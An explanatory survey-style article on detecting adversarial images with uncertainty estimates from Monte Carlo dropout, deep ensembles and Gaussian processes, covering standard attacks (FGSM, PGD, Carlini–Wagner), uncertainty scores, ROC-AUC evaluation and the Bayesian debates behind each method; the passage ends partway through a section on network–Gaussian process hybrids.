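# Monte Carlo dropout, Gaussian processes and ensembles as detectors of adversarial images

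## Adversarial images, uncertainty scores and the grading of detectors

An image classifier, now usually a neural network, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary photographs can still mislabel an adversarial example, which is a picture that somebody has altered slightly to cause an error. A person still sees the same cat or handwritten 7, but the network chooses another label, often with a probability close to 1.

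Early attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly mostly failed, and by 2017 several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting the images instead (Carlini and Wagner, 2017, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*). The model's own uncertainty is an obvious candidate for a detection score. The three ways of measuring it that have attracted the most attention are Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off; ensembles, which compare several separately trained networks; and Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a variance to each prediction and can be applied to a network's features. How well any of them seems to work depends heavily on the attack, what the attacker knows, the uncertainty score and how the experimenter grades the result.

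### The size limit

The usual formal definition, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out, starts from a natural image $x$ and a distance $D$. A second image $x'$ is adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and

$$D(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. Three distances are common. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels differ.

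Papers state $L_\infty$ limits on different scales, which can cause confusion when comparing them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a typical limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, experimenters often allow 0.25 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight to ten times as large. People can still read the digits because each pixel essentially records only ink or no ink.

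The distance limit stands in for the requirement that a person would notice no important change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) includes that requirement in its definition of an adversarial example, which must resemble a valid input to a human. Distance is a crude substitute, and Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect the limit, but it makes robustness measurable. The limit has to be small, because an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify correctly.

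Papers also differ on which images they count as adversarial. Some require that the classifier labelled the original correctly. Others count every output of an attack, so a detector may get credit for flagging images that did not fool the classifier.

### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label $y$ a smaller probability. An attacker can hold the weights still and change the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, does this in one step:

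$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, the most damaging change within an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ would shift every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, which is what the formula does. Each shift is tiny, but an image has thousands of pixel values and the effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed.

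The method takes little computation and often succeeds against an undefended network. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the error rate was 87.15%, and the average probability given to the wrong labels was 96.6%. Such high confidence makes it hard to detect these attacks by looking for uncertain predictions.

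Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM and PGD as two attempts at one problem, finding the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. The PGD update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi_{x+S}$ pulls the image back inside the limit whenever a step has carried it out. For an $L_\infty$ limit this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, is nearly the same procedure. BIM begins at the clean image, while Mądry and colleagues begin PGD at a random point inside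 the limit.

Repetition helps because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and uses it for the whole distance, whereas PGD recomputes it after each short step and can change direction when the slope does. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines through image space and found more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which counts against the idea that the network is close to linear over the attack's full length. When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to end up close to PGD.

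The gap is clearest on a network that partly resists attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images to withstand them. It correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that an attacker using only gradients of this loss could do little better.

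A second difference, which matters more for uncertainty detectors, is that an iterative attacker can choose how far to go. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, point out that an attacker can stop BIM at the first iteration that changes the label or continue well past it. Stopping there leaves the image beside the decision boundary, where two labels are equally probable, while continuing moves it deep into the wrong class.

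The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. Where PGD fixes the size of the change and maximises the damage, this attack fixes the damage and looks for the smallest change that achieves it. In the $L_2$ version, from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker picks a target label $t$ and minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

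Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the raw score before softmax turns it into a probability. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest logit among the other classes, until the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the distance term has almost no effect. A binary search finds a suitable value, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each candidate, so the attack takes far more computation than FGSM, which needs only a single gradient.

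Much of the attack's strength comes from working with logits instead of probabilities. Near a clean image that the network classifies confidently, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes. For one loss built on the softmax output, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial one. No single $c$ works well for both. Logits change much more evenly between the two images. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried against defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

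Any paper on detection should consider the parameter $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the target class barely wins, so its probability is almost equal to its rival's and the prediction looks uncertain. With two classes, a logit lead of $\kappa$ gives the target a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$, which reaches 0.99 at $\kappa = 4.6$. A detector that rejects low-confidence predictions could therefore do well against the attack at $\kappa = 0$ and badly against the same attack at a higher setting.

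### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of detectors distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who does not know there is a detector computes adversarial images against the classifier alone. An attacker with full knowledge also has the detector's parameters, and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. An attacker with partial knowledge knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither the finished detector nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial images made for one model to fool others.

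A non-adaptive attack tries only to change the predicted label, while an adaptive attack also tries to evade the detector, which usually requires a new loss with a term for each goal. Designing that loss takes some skill, because the obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

The term "white-box" is ambiguous in this literature. It means that the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, but an attacker running FGSM may know every weight of the classifier and nothing about the detector. Such an attack is white-box towards the classifier and non-adaptive towards the detector. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines adaptive attacks as white-box attacks in which the analyst explicitly tracks knowledge of the defences, which older papers seldom do so carefully.

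A detector's results can differ widely depending on whether the attack targets it. One detector in Carlini and Wagner's study did not use uncertainty. Its designers had retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of Carlini–Wagner images computed on the original, undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the retrained network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

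Carlini and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a defence must resist non-adaptive attacks, but that testing only for this has very limited utility. They see no justification for studying an attacker who does not know that the defence exists. Their objection applies to claims that a detector works. A failed non-adaptive test is still informative, because a detector that misses images made without regard to it is unlikely to catch images made to evade it.

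They do allow the defender some secrets, just as cryptographers publish an algorithm but keep the key secret. The defender may draw new random numbers for each image, provided the attacker knows their distribution. Monte Carlo dropout fits this rule because the attacker can know how often units switch off without knowing which ones will do so on the next run.

### Why uncertainty might give an attack away

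The case for using uncertainty to detect adversarial images starts from where images lie in the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Most arrangements look like static, and natural images are thought to occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within that space. Moving along the surface can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, which a person would label differently. An adversarial change doesn't alter the label a person would give, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it must push the image off the surface, into a region where the classifier had no training examples and is only extrapolating.

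*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) starts from the same hypothesis. Distance to the surface is hard to measure directly, because pixel distance is a poor measure of visual similarity and density models work poorly in so many dimensions. A model that is more uncertain far from its training data would provide an indirect measure, so adversarial images should receive high uncertainty scores. This inference has gaps, and there are theoretical arguments both for and against it.

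Unfamiliarity is only one source of uncertainty. The hypothesis about adversarial images concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model. The training data leave several sets of weights plausible, and more data would narrow them down. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or its label and remains however much data the model is trained on. For example, a badly written digit could be a 1 or a 7, and a detector that rejects it as an attack has made a mistake.

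### Four scores and a worked example

Suppose a method produces $T$ sampled predictions for one image, where $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities in sample $i$. Dropout and ensembles arrive at these samples by different routes, and a Gaussian process supplies a variance from which one can derive similar scores. Write $\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i$ for the average prediction and $p_{ic}$ for the probability of class $c$ in sample $i$, with $C$ classes in all. The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

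$$H[p] = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. The four scores are then:

- predictive entropy, $H[\bar p]$, which responds to both kinds of uncertainty;
- expected entropy, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H[p_i]$, the average indecision within single samples;
- mutual information, $H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i H[p_i]$, the part of the predictive entropy that comes from disagreement between samples;
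- softmax variance, $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (p_{ic} - \bar p_c)^2$, a more direct measure of how far the samples spread.

Mutual information is also the amount one would expect to learn about the model's weights from being told the image's true label, hence its name. If every plausible set of weights predicts the same thing, one would learn nothing from the label about which set is right.

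Two classes are enough to show how the scores come apart. The values below use natural logarithms.

| Sampled predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

When every sample is (0.5, 0.5), the samples all give the two classes equal probability, as they should for an ambiguous digit. When the predictions alternate between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), each sample is nearly certain and half of them must be wrong, as should happen with an unfamiliar image. Predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases, while mutual information is 0 in the first and 0.637 in the second. Softmax variance also separates them. Smith and Gal explain this by showing that mutual information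 reduces to the variance multiplied by the number of classes if the logarithm is replaced by the first term of its series expansion. The approximation is rough, giving 0.480 instead of 0.637 in the alternating case, but it is also higher there than in the first case.

The bottom row is the problem for detection, because a confident wrong answer on which all the samples agree produces the same numbers as a confident right answer. The formulas don't include the true label. Attacks tend to move images towards this row, because raising the probability of a wrong label concentrates the prediction and lowers its entropy. This also limits mutual information, which can't exceed predictive entropy because expected entropy is never negative. Once the average prediction has reached (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.056, however strange the image.

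### Thresholds, error rates and ROC-AUC

To turn an uncertainty score into a detector, the system needs a threshold. It rejects any image whose score exceeds the threshold and accepts the rest. *RAID* (2020), a paper on another kind of detector, gives the standard definitions: the true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal images that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

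If three adversarial images have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three clean ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 catches two of the three attacks and wrongly rejects one clean image. A threshold of 0.55 catches the same two attacks and rejects no clean images. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In this example, the adversarial image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that adversarial images usually have lower uncertainty scores than clean ones.

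ROC-AUC is convenient because researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. If 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 9 of them and wrongly rejects about 500 clean images. Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform very differently at low false-positive rates, where a usable system would have to operate.

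ROC-AUC also depends on which images serve as negatives. Feinman and colleagues mix clean images with randomly noisy ones. This is a stricter test than clean images alone, because a detector that reacts to any disturbance will flag the noisy images too, which lowers its ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is less informative against an adaptive attacker, who can keep adjusting an image until its score falls below the threshold. The attack's success rate and the size of the change it needs are then more useful measures.

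## How dropout, ensembles and Gaussian processes estimate uncertainty

Predictive entropy, mutual information and softmax variance all summarise a set of predictions, so what they measure depends on where the predictions come from. An adversarial image raises these scores only if it affects the part of the model that varies between predictions, and that part differs from method to method.

### Random masks in training and at test time

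Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting with little extra computation. At each training step it sets the outputs of a random subset of units to zero. Since any unit may be missing, training favours units that are useful in many combinations. At test time, an ordinary dropout network uses every unit and multiplies the weights by the probability of keeping a unit, so that the summed inputs to each unit stay about as large as they were in training.

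Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the switching on at test time. Let $M_i$ be the trained weights of layer $i$. For each of $T$ passes through the network, the procedure draws a mask $z_i$, a list of zeros and ones in which each entry is 1 with probability $r$, and uses the weights

$$W_i = M_i \, \mathrm{diag}(z_i).$$

Each zero in the mask sets one column of the matrix to zero, which removes one unit. The prediction is the average over the $T$ passes, and the uncertainty scores measure how much the passes differ. Training does not change, so the method works on any network that already uses dropout.

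A single layer is enough to show what the spread measures. Suppose the output is $\sum_j m_j x_j z_j$, a sum of inputs $x_j$ times weights $m_j$, with each term present or absent at random. Its variance over masks is

$$r(1-r)\sum_j m_j^2 x_j^2.$$

In a one-layer network, the variance under dropout grows with the size of the weights and the inputs. Its formula has no term for the distance to the training data and none for the number of training examples, which can affect the variance only by changing the weights. *Uncertainty* here therefore means sensitivity to losing units. In a deep network the masks interact and the formula no longer holds exactly, but the procedure still doesn't measure distance to the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) mentions a claim by Osband, an early critic, that Monte Carlo dropout can't capture every type of uncertainty.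 In the one-layer case, for example, ten times as much data should reduce epistemic uncertainty, but at a fixed dropout rate the spread need not shrink at all.

### Gal and Ghahramani's variational reading

Gal and Ghahramani gave a theoretical reason for treating this spread as epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $\omega$ before any data arrive, and updates it on the training set $(X, Y)$ to get a posterior, $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$. To predict the label of a new image, one averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

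$$p(y \mid x, X, Y) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid X, Y)\, d\omega.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution $q(\omega)$ from some simpler family and looks for the member of that family closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Finding the closest member amounts to minimising

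$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega) \,\|\, p(\omega)\big).$$

The integral rewards weights that fit the data, and the KL term penalises departure from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose $q$ to be the distribution that dropout masks generate. They then estimate the integral for each training example with a single random mask, which gives the ordinary loss of one dropout pass. With a Gaussian prior, the KL term becomes approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Many people already add such a penalty, known as weight decay, when they train networks. The total is therefore the usual dropout objective,

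$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(y_n, \hat y_n) + \lambda \sum_i \big(\|W_i\|^2 + \|b_i\|^2\big),$$

where $E$ is the loss on one example, $b_i$ are the constants that layer $i$ adds to its outputs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has already done approximate Bayesian inference. The model behind the approximation is a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each one feeds the next. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) extends the argument to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, and makes the same identification: sampling from $q$ is the same operation as applying dropout.

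Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the result on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them extrapolate. Far from the data, an ordinary dropout network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout was just as wrong, but its samples spread out. The spread depended a good deal on the type of unit. With ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged, two standard deviations were easy to see on the plot. With tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, Gal and Ghahramani drew eight to make the spread visible. The one-layer formula suggests that this is because ReLU outputs can keep growing as the input moves away from the data, and larger outputs give a larger variance.

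### The dispute over whether dropout is Bayesian

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) points out a technical gap in the derivation, which Ghahramani co-wrote: the KL term is undefined for dropout. Under $q$, the weights leaving a unit are either all zero or all at their trained values, so $q$ puts all its probability on isolated points. A Gaussian prior gives any single point a probability of zero. The KL divergence is defined only if $q$ puts no probability where the prior has none, but dropout puts all of its probability there.

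Gal and Ghahramani had already proposed one repair, replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal had proposed another in his doctoral thesis, replacing the prior with a fine grid of points. Hron and colleagues proved that the two repairs lead to the same objective as the Gaussians narrow and the grid becomes finer, once one subtracts a constant that grows without limit. The gradients of this objective match those of the one Gal and Ghahramani had used, so the same training procedure still works. Whether minimising the objective produces a good approximation to the posterior remained an open question. Hron and colleagues also criticise the prior used in Gaussian dropout because it leads to no valid posterior, but this criticism doesn't apply here, since Gaussian dropout is a variant that multiplies units by random numbers instead of switching them off.

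In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) go further and call the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They built a small regression problem in which the true function was a weighted sum of ten fixed curves. Dropout on ten weights allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ masks and so 1,024 possible functions. None of these was the true function, so the dropout posterior assigned it zero probability. The KL divergence of the dropout posterior from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a simple Gaussian approximation and 0.8 for a richer one.

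On its own, this test is too strict to show much, because an ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on a finite set of functions and would fail it. A stronger objection is that the data determine only the trained weights, and the rest of the 1,024 functions come from setting some of those weights to zero. If training ends with two weights at (2, 3), for example, the possible samples are (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). If the data left some combination of weights undetermined, a proper posterior would spread out along that combination, but the dropout samples cannot. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the user usually picks for accuracy, and at a rate of zero the spread disappears however little data there is.

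Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) had drawn a similar conclusion from the dropout rate in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and that a dropout rate chosen without regard to those data does not depend on them. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble whose members share weights.

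For detecting unusual inputs, the label matters less than whether the spread grows away from the training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this on small artificial problems in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They sampled a wavy one-dimensional function, left a gap in the middle of the training range, and fitted a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network and a network with Monte Carlo dropout. They estimated the distribution over the Bayesian network's weights with a slow but accurate sampling method. With 15, 50 or 150 training points, the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout variance stayed almost constant, and in places it was lower away from the data than near it. The same happened in two dimensions, where they withheld a circular region. Inside the circle,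 the dropout network made large errors with no increase in variance.

These were regression problems with tiny networks and a dropout rate of 0.15, very different from image classifiers, and Djupskås and colleagues do not reject the method altogether. The results also seem to conflict with the Mauna Loa experiment. The one-layer formula may reconcile them, since values far beyond the end of a record can increase the activations in a ReLU network, while a gap between training points does not necessarily do so. If so, Monte Carlo dropout can detect extreme inputs but may miss unfamiliar inputs that are not extreme.

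### The recipe for a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, with the same architecture on the same task and average their predicted probabilities. Each network starts from its own random weights and goes through the training data in its own random order. The method estimates uncertainty from the differences between the trained networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do not claim that it is Bayesian.

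Each network in the ensemble trains on a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If seven out of ten people would read a smudged digit as a 7, the best prediction under such a rule is a probability of 0.7 for that label. The standard cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule, so most classifiers need no change. Each member's probabilities can therefore reflect aleatoric uncertainty, while disagreement between members reflects epistemic uncertainty.

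Earlier ensembles often trained each member on a different random sample of the training set, a technique called bagging. A sample drawn with replacement, and as large as the training set, contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks generally improve with more data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, so they trained every member on the full set. Random initial weights and random ordering of the data gave the members enough variety.

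Their recipe has an optional extra step. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they compute an FGSM image $x'$ and minimise the loss on both,

$$L(\theta, x, y) + L(\theta, x', y),$$

with a size limit of 1% of the input range, well below the 8 out of 255 that is typical for attacks on CIFAR-10. This is adversarial training, the same general idea as Mądry and colleagues' defence, but with one weak attack step instead of many. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to smooth the predictions around each training image, so that the probabilities don't change abruptly nearby. On MNIST it improved the results for every ensemble size. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. They concluded that the step isn't always necessary. When comparing ensembles as detectors, it matters whether the members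 had this training, because it changes how they respond to attacks.

With the same number of predictions, the ensembles were more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and SVHN and gave better probabilities. They also did better on unfamiliar images. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested digit classifiers on pictures of letters, the ensemble's predictive entropy rose quickly as they added members. Dropout's entropy rose more slowly, and dropout still gave some letters a digit label with near-certainty. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble can therefore be confident about an unfamiliar image if it closely resembles one of the training classes.

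### Why random starts give more varied functions

All the members of an ensemble train on the same data for the same target, so it isn't obvious that starting from different random weights should make them usefully different. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) investigates this using the loss landscape, in which each possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. Training moves downhill from the starting point, and a large network has many low regions, so different starts end up in different ones.

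Two networks can have different weights but make the same predictions, for example if one is a copy of the other with two units in a layer swapped along with their connections. Fort and colleagues therefore compared predictions as well as weights, using three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, one of them on CIFAR-100 and a larger architecture on ImageNet. Networks trained from different random starts had weights almost at right angles to each other and disagreed on the labels of many test images. Snapshots from a single training run agreed with each other far more.

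Fort and colleagues then took a trained network and generated variants of it in four ways, one of which was dropout. When they mapped the predictions into two dimensions, the dropout variants stayed close to the original network, and none reached the region occupied by another training run. Such maps can distort distances, but a direct measurement showed the same pattern. They counted how often each variant's predicted label differed from the original network's and compared this with the variant's accuracy. A variant can always disagree more by making more mistakes, so disagreement is useful only when it comes without much loss of accuracy. Separately trained networks combined disagreement and accuracy better than any variant did, and the gap was wider on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

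To compare the methods on unfamiliar images, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN. They measured the average divergence between five predictions and their mean, which is mutual information up to a constant factor. It was 0.384 for separate training runs, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.034 for adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight, the least varied of the local methods. They reported no figure for dropout in this test, so the evidence on dropout comes from the comparisons on familiar images.

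Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, attribute the similarity of dropout samples to overlap between the masks. If each unit stays on with probability $r$, two random masks share a fraction

$$\frac{r^2}{1-(1-r)^2} = \frac{r}{2-r}$$

of the units that either of them uses. At a dropout rate of 0.1, which gave their best results on CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.9 and the overlap is 82%. Even at a rate of 0.5 it is 33%. Training adds to the effect. Since dropout draws new masks at every step, each unit has to work with nearly every combination of the others, which pushes the sub-networks towards the same answer.

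Durasov and colleagues propose Masksembles, which fixes a small number of masks before training and controls how much they overlap. Masks with no units in common produce something close to an ensemble of separate networks, while a very large number of random masks reproduces dropout. On a toy classification problem, four masks with heavy overlap behaved almost like a single network. As they reduced the overlap, the predictions away from the training data became steadily more varied. They kept the size of each sub-network constant, so this is good evidence that the reduced overlap caused the change.

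The methods differed only modestly on ordinary unfamiliar images. In telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, a single network reached a ROC-AUC of 0.91, Monte Carlo dropout 0.92, and both Masksembles and a four-member ensemble 0.94. More variety between predictions helped, but the gain over a single network was at most 0.03.

Djupskås and colleagues found the same effect of random starts in their regression problems. When they pooled dropout predictions from networks with different starts, the variance grew in the gap and beyond the data, much as it had for the Gaussian process. The shape of the variance was even closer to the Gaussian process's when they trained the networks without dropout, which suggests that the missing uncertainty came from the random starts rather than the dropout masks.

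Ensemble members are not statistically independent, even when they are trained separately. On a ten-class problem, two classifiers that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors would disagree on about 19% of images. Fort and colleagues found that real pairs disagree less than unrelated errors would imply. The members learn from the same images with the same architecture, so they can acquire the same weakness, and they will give the same wrong answer on an image that exploits it.

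### Gaussian processes: prior, kernel and variance

A Gaussian process puts a probability distribution directly on functions instead of on weights. It treats the value of the unknown function at every input as a random quantity, and assumes that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior. It has a mean, usually zero, and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

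$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The function's values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation fades with distance at a rate set by the length-scale $\ell$. The prior variance $s^2$ measures how far the function's values typically are from zero.

Suppose there are $N$ training inputs with observed values $y$, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the $N \times N$ table of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input. The rules for conditioning Gaussian distributions give the predictive mean and variance of the function at $x_*$:

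$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

A Gaussian process's predictive mean at a test input $x_*$ is a weighted sum of the training values, in which inputs similar to $x_*$ usually have the most influence. The variance starts at its prior value and falls further the more information the training inputs provide about the function's value at $x_*$.

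With one training point, $s = \ell = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}/1.01$. The predictions below assume an observed value of 1.

| Distance from the training point | Predictive mean | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Close to a training point, a Gaussian process's prediction follows the observation. Three length-scales away, the observation has almost no influence, and the predictive mean and variance return to their prior values. Dropout has no comparable mechanism for returning to its prior uncertainty far from the training data.

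The variance formula does not contain $y$, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. A prediction can be badly wrong and still have a low variance if its input is close to the training inputs. The variance also levels off with distance. It is practically the same at distance 3 as at distance 300, so the score barely separates unusual inputs from very unusual ones beyond a few length-scales. The choice of length-scale also has a large effect. If $\ell$ were 10 in the example above, the variance at distance 1 would be about 0.02 instead of 0.64.

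### Inducing points

These formulas are hard to apply to image classification. Inverting $K + \sigma^2 I$ takes a number of operations proportional to $N^3$, which limits the exact method to a few thousand training examples. The formulas are also exact only for numerical outputs with Gaussian noise, and class labels are not outputs of this kind.

Inducing points deal with both difficulties. The user picks a number $M$, much smaller than $N$, and introduces $M$ artificial inputs $Z$ that summarise the training set. The model keeps an approximate Gaussian distribution $q$ over the function's values at these points and predicts everything else from them. Training adjusts both the positions of the points and the distribution $q$. In the version that Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, used, it does so by maximising

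$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_{x_n})}\big[\log p(y_n \mid f_{x_n})\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f_Z) \,\|\, p(f_Z)\big),$$

where $f_x$ is the function's value at $x$. This is variational inference again, with one term for fit and one for staying near the prior. The sum runs over single examples, so training can proceed in small batches as it does for a neural network, and the expectation allows any rule for turning function values into class probabilities.

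The approximation also makes the variance fall only near the inducing points, rather than near every training input as in an exact Gaussian process. In the one-point example, even a training image three length-scales away from the only inducing point would keep a variance of about 1.00. If the inducing points are too few or badly placed, a detector will reject ordinary images.

### Training a network and a Gaussian process together

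The other problem is the kernel. An RBF kernel on raw pixels treats two photographs as similar if their pixels match, which, as the previous section noted, is a poor guide to what they show. Neural networks are good at turning pixels into features that reflect the content, so a hybrid passes each image through a network $h$ and applies the kernel to the features, $k(h(x), h(x'))$.

Bradshaw and colleagues replace the layer of a convolutional network that produces class probabilities with a Gaussian process. The process has one function for each class. The class whose function has the highest value gets almost all the probability, $1 - \beta$, and the other classes share the remaining $\beta$. Gradients pass back through the Gaussian process into the network, so the network's features and the classifier are learned together. Earlier hybrids, including one by Hinton and Salakhutdinov, followed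 the same general plan, and other groups combined it with methods for large datasets around the time of Bradshaw's work.

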